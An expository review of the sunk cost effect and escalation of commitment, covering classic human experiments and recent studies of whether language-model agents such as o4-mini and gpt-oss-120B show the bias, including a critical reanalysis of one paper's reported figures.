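# Sunk costs in language-model agents and in decisions delegated to AI

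## The sunk cost effect in people and how to test for it

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that someone has already spent and cannot recover. In standard economic theory, sunk costs should not affect a decision, because they are the same whichever option a person chooses. People often take them into account anyway, for example by sitting through a bad film because they paid for the ticket, or by voting more money for a canal because so much of it is already built. The sunk cost effect is a greater tendency to continue something because of a past investment, with future costs and benefits held equal. It is also called the Concorde fallacy, after the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding although they knew it would never succeed commercially.

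Psychologists have run experiments on the sunk cost effect since the 1970s, mostly with people. A newer question is whether language-model agents show it too. These agents are language models that act over several steps, using tools or spending a budget, and see the results. They now allocate money, place bets and work through long tasks, so they have many chances to keep investing in a failing choice because of what they have already spent. A person can also delegate a decision to an agent, letting it make or carry out the decision instead of only asking it for advice. Delegation might stop the person's earlier spending from distorting the decision, or the distortion might persist. Answering either question requires knowing what counts as a sunk cost effect and what only looks like one, and most of the groundwork for that comes from research on people.

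### The forward-looking rule

The prospects of an option are its future costs, benefits and probabilities, counted from now. A decider who looks only at prospects continues a project when

p × V − C > A

where p is the probability of success, V the value of success, C the cost that remains, and A what the best alternative would bring, net of its own costs.

Suppose a company has spent $9 million on a new engine. Finishing it will take another $1 million. The engineers give it a 30% chance of success, and success would bring in $4 million. Continuing is then worth 0.3 × 4 − 1 = $0.2 million. If the company could put the same $1 million into an existing engine for a net gain of $0.5 million, it should stop. Putting the past spending into the sum changes the totals and leaves the comparison as it was:

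| Already spent | Expected total if it continues | Expected total if it stops | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | −$0.3 million | $0 | −$0.3 million |
| $9 million | −$8.8 million | −$8.5 million | −$0.3 million |

Only money that can't be recovered drops out in this way. If the company could sell the half-built engine for $2 million, that $2 million would count toward the value of stopping.

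Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, define the effect in terms of probabilities. Take two options, X and Y, and a quantity r of resources that a person has sunk into X. The person shows the sunk cost effect if

P(X after spending r) > P(X after spending nothing)

provided that r does not itself change how good X or Y is. The proviso matters. Someone who has practised the violin for years probably gets more out of playing it than a beginner does, so carrying on with the violin is no sign of the effect. Ronayne and colleagues keep the word "fallacy" for the narrower case in which the person also believes, wrongly, that X is the better option.

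### The equal-prospects test

Experiments can test for the sunk cost effect by comparing two groups that decide whether to continue with the same prospects. One group decides after a large past investment, and the other after a small one or none. The size of the effect is the first group's continuation rate minus the second's. If 60% continue after the large investment and 45% after the small one, the effect is 15 percentage points. The result can also be negative. Heath (1995), cited by Ronayne and colleagues, argued that people who set a fixed budget for an activity may quit too early because they feel they have already spent enough on it.

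A high continuation rate in a single group does not by itself prove a sunk cost effect, even when the project looks hopeless from outside, because the remaining cost may be small. A bridge that needs one more span can be worth finishing even if nobody should have begun it, and the same is true of most projects that are 90% complete.

Past investment may also carry information. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) discusses someone who has waited a long time for a bus and wonders whether to take a taxi. Northcraft and Wolf (1984) had pointed out that the longer one waits, the more likely the bus is to come soon, so the time already spent can be a sensible reason to keep waiting.

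Optimism can also make people continue too often. A manager who gives every project a 70% chance of success, when the true figure is 30%, will continue far too often, but at the same rate after large and small investments. Optimism contributes to the sunk cost effect only when the past investment itself makes the manager more optimistic.

A neat example of the test comes from work on mice by Maestripieri and Alleva (1991), which the essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* recounts. Mother mice defend their litters against intruders. Some of the mothers had raised four pups since birth and others eight, and from one group of eight the experimenters removed four pups a few hours before an intruder arrived. The mothers in that group had cared for twice as many young as the mothers of four, but now had the same number left to protect. They defended the litter no more fiercely than the mothers who had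 only ever had four. Mothers with eight pups present fought harder than both. So the past investment differed, the prospects did not, and the difference in behaviour was nil. (The question is not closed for rodents: Ronayne and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Sweis and colleagues that did report a sunk cost effect in mice and rats.)

### Staw's investment experiment

The best-known early experiment, in *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976), is about escalation of commitment. This is broader than the sunk cost effect because it includes putting more resources, for any reason, into a course of action that has begun to fail.

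Staw gave 240 business students the part of a finance executive in a company with falling earnings. Half of them chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would receive $10 million for research and development. The other half learned that someone else had already made that choice. All of them then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or gone on declining, and divided a further $20 million between the two divisions. The average sums that went to the division chosen the first time, in millions of dollars, were these:

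| | Chosen division recovered | Chosen division declined |
|---|---|---|
| Participant had made the first choice | 9.18 | 13.07 |
| Someone else had made the first choice | 8.35 | 9.43 |

An even split would have given each division $10 million. Only the participants who had picked a division and watched it fail gave it more than that. Participants who had made the first choice gave $3.64 million more than those who hadn't when the results were bad, and $0.83 million more when they were good.

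The past investment was $10 million in all four cells, so these figures, though often cited as evidence of the sunk cost effect, don't show whether participants would have put in less after a smaller first investment. Staw varied only who had made the first decision and how it had turned out. Prospects are equal within the right-hand column, so the gap between 13.07 and 9.43 is good evidence that responsibility for a decision affected the next one.

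The finding has also replicated poorly. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, reran the condition that had produced the $13.07 million and saw no escalation. Some types of participant cut the failing division's funds, and others split the money about evenly. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, translated Staw's materials into Polish and analysed 365 participants, about 50% more than in the original. Responsibility made no detectable difference, alone or combined with bad results. Participants gave more to the division that was doing well, the reverse of the pattern in Staw's means. However, Białek and colleagues did not ask the participants who made the first choice to write a short justification of it, as Staw had. That omission may have mattered if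 escalation comes from the need to justify oneself.

Other attempts have had mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study (one whose researchers published their plan before collecting data), reports partial support for Staw. Earlier work that Białek and colleagues review found escalation in simulated managerial decisions but not in a marketing task, and among German participants but not Chinese ones.

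### Theatre tickets and the radar-blank plane

Arkes and Blumer varied the investment itself in a field experiment at the ticket window of the Ohio University Theater. The first 60 people who came to buy a season ticket got one of three prices at random: the normal $15, $2 off, or $7 off. The seller explained the discounts as a promotion. The experimenters excluded six people who were buying as couples, which left 18 who had paid full price, 19 with the small discount and 17 with the large one. They tracked ticket use with colour-coded stubs.

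Over the first five plays of the season, the full-price group used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 with the $2 discount and 3.29 with the $7 discount. Everyone held the same booklet for the same plays, and prices were assigned at random, so the groups' prospects were equal. The design is one of the cleanest in the field and used real money, but its evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The differences between the full-price group and each discount group are statistically significant only with a one-tailed test, which counts differences in the predicted direction alone. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly (2.28, 1.84 and 2.18). People who had saved $7 also went about as often as people who had saved $2, whereas one would expect a larger sunk cost to have a larger effect.

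In the plane experiment, students answered a questionnaire in which they imagined being president of an airline company that had put $10 million into a research project for a plane invisible to conventional radar. When the project is 90% complete, another firm starts selling such a plane, and its model is faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) said the company should spend the last 10% of the research funds to finish. Another group read that the company had not yet invested anything and that an employee had proposed spending the last $1 million of its research funds on developing such a plane, with the same superior rival already on the market. Of those 60 students, 10 (17%) said yes, a difference of just under 69 percentage points.

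The two stories differ in more than the money spent. In the first, $10 million of work has produced a nearly finished plane. In the second, the company would have to build one from scratch for $1 million, and a reader might well suspect that it would be a poor plane. To address this problem, Arkes and Blumer ran the second story again with $10 million in place of $1 million, and again 10 of 60 students said yes. That removes the worry about a cheap product, but these students had to commit ten times as much new money as the students with the nearly finished plane. Conlon and Garland (1993) later varied the sum spent and the degree of completion separately in similar investment scenarios. Nearness to completion affected people's decisions, and the sum spent had little effect. The 69 points are therefore best read as the joint effect of money spent and work nearly done.

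In a follow-up, students estimated the plane's chance of financial success. The average estimate was 41% when the scenario included the $10 million investment and 34% when it did not. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the higher estimate led people to continue or whether people adopted it to make sense of continuing. Either way, part of the effect may come from the forecast, because a person can apply the forward-looking rule correctly to a probability that the past investment has already inflated.

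Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin, that the trips fell on the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan, apparently because it had cost more. In a later version, students imagined that they had won a radio prize, a free choice between the two trips, and had learned from a travel agent what each was worth. Of 86 students, 44 still chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer wanted to see whether the effect weakens when people have none of their own money at stake, and they drew no firm conclusion. But there is no sunk cost when nothing has been spent, so students in both versions may have taken the higher price as a sign of the better trip.

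### How large the effect is, and where it fails to appear

The best large-sample evidence from a scenario comes from *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), which reports a set of classic experiments run at 36 sites. In one, participants imagined that their favourite football team had an important game on a freezing day, and said how likely they were to go. Some imagined that they had paid a lot for their ticket, and others that a friend had given it to them for free. Across more than 6,000 people, the paid-ticket group was more inclined to go by about 0.3 of a standard deviation, a real but modest effect. With one person picked at random from each group, the one with the paid ticket would be more inclined to go about 58% of the time.

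The experiment by Ronayne and colleagues is among the most informative of those with real stakes. They recruited participants online and had one group count letters in blocks of Latin text. Those who did well enough earned a lottery with a 10% chance of $10. The researchers then made them an unexpected offer to swap it, for free, for a lottery with a 20% chance of $10. The second lottery is better whatever a person's attitude to risk, yet 23% of the 268 people who had earned the first one kept it. A comparison group of 197 people received the inferior lottery as a gift, and 7% of them kept it. That 7% reflects the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more because one owns it, together with any inattention. The remaining 16 percentage points are the added effect of having worked for the lottery. One weakness of the comparison is that the first group contains only people who succeeded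 at the counting task, and they may differ from people who received a lottery without any test.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, support the existence of escalation in general. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* cites pooled analyses from 2005 and 2009 that found a problem with sunk costs, especially in software projects. It also uses the large meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues (2012) to argue that escalation has several causes, including people protecting their image, conflicts of interest between managers and owners, and a lack of information or options. An average across behaviour with such mixed causes does not estimate the sunk cost effect as the equal-prospects test defines it.

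Several careful experiments have found little or no sunk cost effect. Friedman and colleagues (2007) found only limited evidence of it in a computer task with real payoffs, though Ronayne and colleagues object that the participants had not caused the sunk cost by their own actions. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) tested the same people on hypothetical scenarios and on a task with real behaviour. Participants showed the usual effect in the scenarios but the reverse in the task, where they continued less after a larger investment. The evidence is even weaker for mental effort. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) note that a series of direct replications failed to reproduce an early report of a sunk cost effect for cognitive work, and that researchers still dispute whether mental effort produces the effect.

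Penny auctions, in which every bid costs money whether or not it wins, do provide field evidence for the effect. The effect is generally large and easy to produce in written scenarios, but smaller and less reliable when people make real choices. Testing a new kind of decision-maker with the old scenarios will therefore probably show a large effect simply because the scenarios are written.

Knowledge of economics does not seem to protect people much against the sunk cost effect. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to an economics class that had covered sunk costs that semester. A third of the students chose the $100 trip, about the same share as among psychology students who had never taken economics. Thinking style may matter more. In the lottery experiment, people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of sums with tempting wrong answers, were less likely to keep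 the worse lottery. Białek and colleagues found no such link for escalation, but they had also found no escalation for thinking style to explain.

### Why people do it

Staw explained the effect as self-justification. People put in more money to avoid admitting, to others or to themselves, that their first decision was a mistake. This can't be the only cause, because the effect shrinks but does not disappear when the person deciding had no part in the original choice. Arkes and Blumer rewrote the plane story so that it concerned "Acme Airlines" and the student merely gave an opinion. When the money had already been invested, 37 of 58 students said the firm should finish, compared with 2 of 37 when it had not, a gap of 58 percentage points. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, similarly found that responsibility and bad results both contributed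 to escalation, but neither was necessary for it.

If the sunk cost effect comes from self-justification, a decision-maker with no reputation or self-image should not show it, because it has nothing to justify. It should also make no difference whether the decision-maker or a predecessor made the first investment.

Arkes and Blumer favoured dislike of waste as the explanation for the effect. In their simplest example, someone has bought two identical frozen dinners, one on sale for $3 and the other for $5. A guest cancels after both have been heated, and one must be thrown away. There is no reason to prefer either, and 66 of 89 students had no preference, but 21 chose to eat the $5 dinner and only 2 the $3 one. In another scenario, the owner of a printing company can buy a bankrupt competitor's excellent press for $10,000. When the company had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 49 of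 64 students would buy the press. When it had spent the $200,000 on a new press of its own, only 43 of 81 would, although the bargain offered the same proportional improvement. Buying the second press would have made the first look wasteful. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a registered replication of three later scenarios by Arkes, confirmed the results of two. In one of those two, participants rated minimising waste as their most important reason.

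If the dislike of waste is an unpleasant emotion, a decider without feelings should not have it. Arkes and Ayton (1999) instead describe it as the overextension of a sensible rule, "Don't waste", to cases where the waste has already happened. A program that had picked up this rule from human writing could apply it just as people do, without any emotion. The sunk cost effect should then depend heavily on wording, becoming stronger when a scenario mentions waste and weaker when it describes the same facts neutrally.

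The remaining explanation comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value risky outcomes. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Losses weigh more than equal gains, which is loss aversion proper, and each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. It is the second feature that does the work here, as Thaler (1980) showed with a ticket holder in a snowstorm. Let a loss of x dollars feel like −√x. Suppose that sitting through the storm is as bad as losing $9, so that it feels like −3, and that the pleasure of the game is worth exactly +3. Someone with a free ticket is then indifferent between going and staying at home. Someone who paid $16 and still feels that loss compares

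- staying at home: −√16 = −4
- going: 3 − √(16 + 9) = 3 − 5 = −2

and goes. The storm hurts less because it comes on top of a loss already booked. Prospect theory adds that people find certain losses especially repellent, and stopping a project makes its loss certain, while a long shot keeps it open.

Jessup, Assaad and Wick (2018), in *Why choose wisely if you have already paid?*, tested an implication of this account with a roulette wheel that had three colours, one covering 40% of the area and the others 30% each. The prize was the same for every colour, so the largest was always the best bet. Participants who played for free chose it 82% of the time, while those who paid €0.50 before each spin chose it 64% of the time. The groups were small and uneven (9 and 31 people) and the prizes differed between them, but the effect reappeared in a second study with 77 people and better-matched stakes.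 The payment was gone whichever colour a person picked, so the choice could neither waste it nor justify it. The result is consistent with a shift in the reference point. It shows that paying can make choices worse, but not that paying makes people persist, because participants were not deciding whether to continue.

Under this last explanation, the effect does not depend on reputation or require feelings. A decider will gamble to get back to zero if it carries the past payment forward as a running loss and gives each further loss less weight than the one before, but not if it starts a new tally at each decision. None of the three explanations covers all the evidence. The frozen dinners involve no risk, the roulette wheel involves no waste, and the Acme story gives the student no decision to justify. Several mechanisms probably produce the same behaviour, in which case a decider could lack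 one of them and still show the effect.

### The case for honouring sunk costs

Some writers doubt that honouring sunk costs is as foolish as textbooks suggest, partly because continuing can help a person's reputation. Umphres (2020) ran four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, who rated decision makers. They rated those who continued after a prior investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who stopped. Without a prior investment, the pattern reversed. A manager who knows this has a reason to continue that does not appear in the project's accounts. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* makes the similar point that the politicians and officials who kept the Concorde programme going did not bear the nation's loss.

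In *Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions*, Domeier, Sachse and Schäfer (2018) gave 106 participants the chance to win money in a functionality test, using either a solution they had developed themselves or an alternative with a higher chance of winning. Participants chose their own solution most often, and an exercise meant to prompt self-reflection did not change that. The researchers argue that sticking with it served a need to feel competent, and that the choice was rational for that purpose even though it lowered their chance of winning money.

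Another defence of taking sunk costs into account is based on limited memory. Baliga and Ely (2011) consider an investor who remembers how much a project cost but not why it once looked promising. An investor who paid a lot presumably had good reasons, so the amount is a rough guide to the forgotten information.

The argument from learning is broader. McAfee and colleagues (2007), whom the essay quotes, consider a project of unknown total cost. Whether to continue depends on the hazard, the chance that the next dollar will complete the project. A large past investment is a reason to go on if the hazard rises with spending, as with the bus, and a reason to stop if it falls, as when one searches the same room for lost keys a fifth time. Past spending is irrelevant to a rational investor only if the hazard is constant. Hoeffler (2008) adds that people who always drop a project for the next attractive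 one never find out what finished projects are worth, so some stubbornness lets them learn this in exchange for a little immediate gain. If that is right, honouring sunk costs should be most common among people with the least experience. There is some evidence of this: in one study that the essay cites, the share of answers that ignored sunk costs rose from 16% among the youngest children to 37% among adults. The effect should also weaken where people get feedback and can learn, and the essay lists several experiments in which it did.

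But all of these defences work by changing the prospects. A reputation for steadiness is a future benefit and belongs in V, as does the satisfaction of seeing one's own design win. Forgotten reasons and rising hazards affect p. Once the formula includes them, the sum already spent makes no further difference. The defences are a good reason to distrust many everyday accusations of sunk cost thinking, and they explain why persistence in the field is such weak evidence of the effect. They are much less able to explain persistence in an experiment that states the prospects explicitly. An anonymous online worker who holds a 10% chance of $10 and turns down a 20% chance of the same sum has no audience to impress, no forgotten reasons to consider and nothing to learn about the odds.

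The 23% who kept the worse lottery halved their chance of winning. They may have been following a habit that serves them well outside the laboratory, which would make the effect easier to excuse.

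## A corporate investment task given to a language model

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave Staw's two-stage investment task to o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, in 6,500 trials across four studies. The model invested alone, advised someone else, deliberated with a second model, or played an executive with a personal stake in a failing division. They concluded that it rarely escalates its commitment when it decides alone, but does so heavily among peers or under pressure. OpenAI has since replaced o4-mini with much stronger models. Nobody appears to have published a replication on one of them, so the evidence on newer models comes from related experiments.

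### The model as investor

The model played Staw's finance executive. It either chose between consumer products and industrial products for the first investment or inherited a predecessor's choice. It then divided the further $20 million between the two divisions. After bad results, o4-mini gave the failing division an average of $4.65 million if it had made the first choice itself and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. Staw's participants gave an average of $13.07 million and $9.43 million, respectively, in the same two situations.

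o4-mini gave the failing division about a quarter of the budget in both cases. It gave $4.65 million when the first choice had been its own, $0.53 million less than when it had not. The difference is under 3% of the budget and is the reverse of the human pattern. If the model had been defending its earlier decision, it should have given more to the division it had chosen itself. A purely forward-looking investor would have given the same amount in both cases, because the division's prospects didn't depend on who had picked it.

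The contrast with people is less sharp because the human result is in doubt. Białek and colleagues failed to replicate it, and Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) obtained mixed results when they repeated Staw's experiment and extended it to changes of responsibility.

Barkett and colleagues interpret the low allocations as rational cost-benefit reasoning. The amounts alone can't establish that, because past earnings don't determine how much each division would gain from new research money. Research might help a declining division most, or the division might be beyond saving. An investor who simply backed whichever division was doing better would allocate much the same amounts. To distinguish this rule from cost-benefit reasoning, an experiment would have to state future returns explicitly and make the declining division the better prospect in some trials.

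The model may also have recognised the task. Staw's experiment is famous, and the texts that describe it usually add that escalating was a mistake. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) shows how much recognition can matter. It uses Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant answers. Bose scripted the other participants and tested gpt-oss-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has released. The model never followed the wrong majority when the prompt presented a routine group task, but it followed the majority in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the Asch experiment. That rate was 39.2% when Bose also replaced the lines with invented material. With Staw's task, recognition would more likely push a model toward the textbook answer and make it look less prone to escalation than it is. Barkett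 and colleagues could check this by changing the company, the divisions and the wording while keeping the task's structure.

Other experiments on whether models favour their own earlier decisions give mixed results. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 older models on 30 biases in management scenarios. For escalation of commitment, they compared a model's answers when the past decision was its own with its answers when someone else had made it. Most of their tests use the score

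m = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the two answers and k is +1 or −1, depending on the order of the options. GPT-4o scored 0.12 on escalation, which would correspond to answers of 5.0 and 4.4 on a seven-point scale. That is a tendency in the human direction, but a weak one next to the same model's 0.60 for anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports a stronger attachment to past choices. A model that could see its earlier answer to a question tended to keep it, but this tendency almost disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model of similar size. Language models can therefore treat their own past choices differently from others'. o4-mini may have behaved differently because the investment task shows the model years of poor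 results before it decides again. In search tasks on more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports almost no difference between continuing one's own work and continuing inherited work.

### The model as adviser

In the next study, o4-mini judged someone else's proposal for the second round of funding instead of dividing the money. After bad results, it never supported proposals to reinvest in the failing division, but it supported proposals to shift money away from that division in only 12.6% of cases.

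The model's 0% support for the first proposal mostly reflects a general reluctance to endorse proposals, rather than resistance to escalation. An adviser who wanted the company out of the failing division would have rejected the first proposal and welcomed the second, for support rates near 0% and 100%. An adviser who disliked every proposal would have produced 0% and 0%, which is much closer to the model's 0% and 12.6%. Only the 12.6-point difference between the model's two rates reflects a preference for one direction over the other.

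This reluctance has several possible explanations. In the investor study, o4-mini left about a quarter of the money with the failing division, and a model that prefers such a split could object to both a plan to reinvest and a plan to pull out. It might also have wanted more information before supporting any large change. Or it may simply have preferred the status quo, although Malberg and colleagues found that the older models they tested preferred change on average.

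Support rates can't distinguish between these explanations or show what would happen to the money after a rejection. If the division keeps its funding unless someone acts, an adviser who rejects the shift is in effect letting the investment continue. Asking the adviser to name a sum would have given a better measure that could also be compared with the investor study.

### Two models deliberating

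Barkett and colleagues then had two agents discuss the allocation, in 500 trials. In about half of them, one agent was a vice president who made the decision after hearing from an adviser. In the rest, the two decided jointly as peers. The paper reports escalation in 46.2% of trials with a single decider and 99.2% of trials with peers, and warns that deliberation between models may amplify bias instead of correcting it. The reported results are these:

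| Who decided | Trials | Escalation rate | Mean share for consumer products |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decider with an adviser | 249 | 46.2% | 0.462 |
| Two peers | 251 | 99.2% | 0.992 |
| All trials | 500 | 72.8% | 0.487 |

The last column is impossible as it stands. Given the two condition means, the mean over all trials would have to be

(249 × 0.462 + 251 × 0.992) / 500 = 0.728

and not 0.487. The 0.728 is also the overall escalation rate, because the two condition means are the escalation rates over again, written as decimals.

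Another reported number suggests that the 0.487 is correct and the condition means are wrong. The sums that the two divisions received differed by $12.70 million on average, with a standard deviation of $7.54 million. If consumer products receives a share s of $20 million, the difference is 20 × |2s − 1|. The average of (2s − 1)² can therefore be worked out in two ways:

- from the differences: (12.70/20)² + (7.54/20)² = 0.545
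- from the overall mean share of 0.487 and its reported standard deviation of 0.369: 4 × 0.369² + (2 × 0.487 − 1)² = 0.545

The match is too close to be an accident. So in a typical trial the agents put most of the money into one division, but across all trials consumer products received slightly less than half.

This makes it unclear what Barkett and colleagues counted as escalation. They may have counted every trial in which the agents gave more money to whichever division had received the first investment, and then copied the rates into the wrong column, in which case the 99.2% could be sound. Or they may have counted the choice of consumer products at some step, which would explain why the rates appear under that heading. The 99.2% would then show that peers nearly always picked consumer products, which is escalation only if that division was failing and they had backed it before.

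The reported figures rule out one version of this second reading, in which a trial counted as escalation when consumer products received at least half of the $20 million. If 72.8% of trials gave consumer products a share of at least 0.5 and the mean share was 0.487, the standard deviation could be at most 0.360, but the paper reports 0.369.

The direction of the result may also be reported backwards. The paper gives about 68 as the expected number of escalations in each condition if the decision structure made no difference. With 364 escalations in 500 trials, the expected number should be about 182, and 68 is the expected number of trials *without* escalation. This may be a slip in the text, but if the labels in the data were swapped, the true escalation rates would be 53.8% with one decider and 0.8% with peers, the opposite of the headline finding. The paper's discussion does not resolve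 this, because it describes the decisions in the first three studies as rational and then describes near-universal escalation among peers.

The test statistic (a chi-square of 174.77) does follow from the reported counts. The agents' choices clearly differed in some way between peers and a single decider. To tell whether the difference was in escalation, a reader would need records of which division each pair had backed first and how it then split the $20 million.

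Even a corrected table would have limited use, because in every trial the earlier results were bad and the agents were responsible for the first choice. Without trials in which the division had recovered or someone else had chosen it, the table could not show whether deliberation strengthened a bias or only changed how the agents allocate money.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, avoid this problem. They had GPT-4o play the participants in three foreign-policy experiments that Kertzer and colleagues (2022) had run on people, none of them about sunk costs. One experiment asks participants to choose a response to an epidemic, with the outcomes described as either lives lost or lives saved. Participants decide alone, in a group of peers, or as advisers to a leader, and the researchers measure the effect of the wording separately in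 each setting. In groups, the simulated and human effects were in the same direction in five of six comparisons. Among the human participants, neither form of group decision significantly weakened the biases seen in individuals. A sunk cost experiment could use the same design, with a large or small past investment in place of the two wordings.

There is also little reason to assume that models simply conform to one another. In Bose's Asch experiment, none of three models followed the wrong majority in more than 1% of trials when the prompt did not name the experiment. But those questions had an obvious right answer, unlike the question of how to divide a research budget, where a model has less basis for keeping its position when a peer disagrees.

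### An executive with stock options

In the last study, o4-mini played an executive who had championed Division A of a company, and whose career and stock options depended on it. The division was failing. The model had $50 million to allocate and gave Division A an average of 68.95%, or about $34.5 million. Division A received at least 60% in 97.45% of the 2,000 trials.

Those trials are less informative than their number suggests, because the model evidently gave a few fixed answers repeatedly. The 25th percentile and the median share are both 64.61%, so at least a quarter of the trials gave that share. The 75th percentile and the maximum are both 83.60%, so at least another quarter gave 83.60%. Repeating one prompt 2,000 times gives a precise estimate for that prompt, but not for the many other ways of describing the same executive.

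The larger weakness is the lack of a control group. Every trial included the past investment, the threatened career and the stock options. Barkett and colleagues found that the average allocation was 19 percentage points above an even split, but an unbiased answer would not necessarily be an even split. In the investor study, where o4-mini had no such role, it gave a failing division about a quarter of the money. Barkett and colleagues also estimate that the identity framing accounts for about 44% of the variance in escalation, but the framing was the same in every trial, so it can't account for any difference between them. They got the estimate by sorting the answers into four brackets of unequal width and testing whether each bracket held a quarter of the trials.

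The stock options would be a problem even with a control group, because they are a forward-looking incentive. Suppose the options will pay the executive $2 million if Division A recovers, and each extra $10 million invested raises the chance of recovery by 5 percentage points. Each extra $10 million is then worth an expected $100,000 to the executive, even if the company would earn more by spending it elsewhere. The same is true for a new executive who has never invested in the division. Favouring Division A may be bad for the shareholders, but the conflict of interest explains it without any sunk cost. A threatened career creates the same incentive if the division's recovery would save it.

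It is also unclear whether the 68.95% reflects a bias in the model or its skill at playing a part. A novelist asked what this executive would do might well give the same answer. Part of the effect may come directly from the wording of the role. Bose added one sentence to the prompt of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, saying that it was warm and cooperative and highly valued group harmony. Its conformity in the named version of the Asch experiment rose from 0.4% to 46.2%. Bose treats the increase as the effect of an instruction, because a sentence about group harmony comes close to telling the model to agree with the group.

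*Consistent but Biased* (2026), a paper on clinical decisions by groups of models, cites research in which the story around a task explained several times more of the variation in behaviour than the assigned persona did. The persona effects that carried over from one story to another came from descriptions whose words corresponded to actions. A description of someone who has championed Division A corresponds closely to the action of funding it.

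Comparing the executive with a model that has no role would show how much the identity contributes. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) makes this kind of comparison with four agents, which either play stakeholders, such as an industrialist and a government, or receive no role description. However, the agents without roles are also told to reason toward a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no party would gain by changing only its own choice. Any difference could therefore come from the missing role or from the added instruction. The simplest control for the executive would remove the professional identity and leave the rest of the prompt, including the stock options, unchanged.

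### What bears on sunk costs

None of the four studies compared a large past investment with a small one, so none measured a sunk cost effect. The investor study provides the only substantial evidence about sunk costs, and that evidence is indirect. The study held prospects equal while varying who had made the first choice, and o4-mini did not invest more when it had made that choice itself. This is evidence from one model against self-justification, a proposed cause of the effect. The study did not test whether o4-mini would respond to the amount spent, for instance by overextending a rule against waste. The adviser study shows only that the model did not endorse reinvestment. The peer and executive studies had the most striking results, but these are not evidence of a sunk cost effect.

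With small changes, the executive scenario could test for a sunk cost effect. In half of the trials, the model would be told that the company had already spent $40 million on Division A, and in the other half, $1 million. The forecasts, stage of completion and stock options would be identical. The difference between the two average allocations would be the sunk cost effect. Running both versions again without the professional identity would show whether identity makes the effect larger. If the model gave Division A about 69% in all four cases, neither the past spending nor the identity would matter, and the stock options would be the most likely explanation for the allocation.

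Work on newer models gives some reason not to generalise from o4-mini's readiness to move money. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) adapts a task that other researchers designed to study why people persist with goals they should abandon. The player chooses whether to fill a net with crabs, octopuses or fish, and each trial offers different amounts of each animal. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B were about as biased toward persisting as people were, and GPT-5 was more biased. The other models varied widely.

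This task resembles an agent's work more than a single budget decision does, because the player chooses repeatedly and sees the net fill up. But it does not isolate the effect of sunk costs. A nearly full net needs only a few more animals, so the tendency to finish it is partly sensible. Persisting more than that justifies is a mistake, but attachment to the chosen goal or poor planning could cause it, as could the effort already spent. Persistence also did not always reduce overall performance much. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose almost optimally once it had given up a goal, and it completed slightly more goals than the average person, although that difference was not statistically significant.

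## Short scenarios with and without a past investment

A short written scenario can supply the comparison that the corporate investment studies lack. A researcher gives a model the same decision many times, half the time with a sentence about money already spent, and compares how often it chooses to continue. Both versions could, for example, use this text:

> A shipping company has a half-finished route-planning program. Finishing it would cost $1 million and have a 10% chance of saving the company $3 million. The company could instead spend the $1 million on a supplier's program, for a certain net gain of $0.5 million. Should it finish its own program?

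Only one further sentence would differ:

- With a past investment: "The company has spent $6 million on its program so far and cannot recover any of it."
- Without one: "The company got its program for free when it took over a competitor."

Finishing is worth 0.1 × 3 − 1 = −$0.7 million in both cases, so the company should buy the supplier's program. Without the sentence about the takeover, a reader might assume that the company had paid for the work already done on the half-finished program.

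### The PsyAgentBench result

Bose ran a test of this kind as part of PsyAgentBench, the collection of psychology experiments that also includes the Asch conformity test. The model was gpt-oss-120B, and the measure was its continuation rate with a sentence about prior investment minus its rate without one. Bose repeated the test in twelve cells, which combined three features of the prompt:

- It either named the psychology experiment or presented the decision as a routine task.
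- It used either a textbook scenario or one about invented projects.
- It gave the model no persona, an agreeable one or a skeptical one.

With 160 trials per cell, the effect was exactly zero in nine of the twelve. In the other three, all with the skeptical persona, it was 0.006, −0.013 and −0.019. These are differences of one, two and three answers out of 160. The negative values mean the model continued slightly less often after an investment.

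Bose compares these results with a human effect of about 0.35, or 35 percentage points. Bose took that figure from published research and did not give people the same scenarios. Human results also vary widely with the wording, and the gap for the radar-blank plane was almost 69 points. The model clearly behaved differently from the participants in those studies, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

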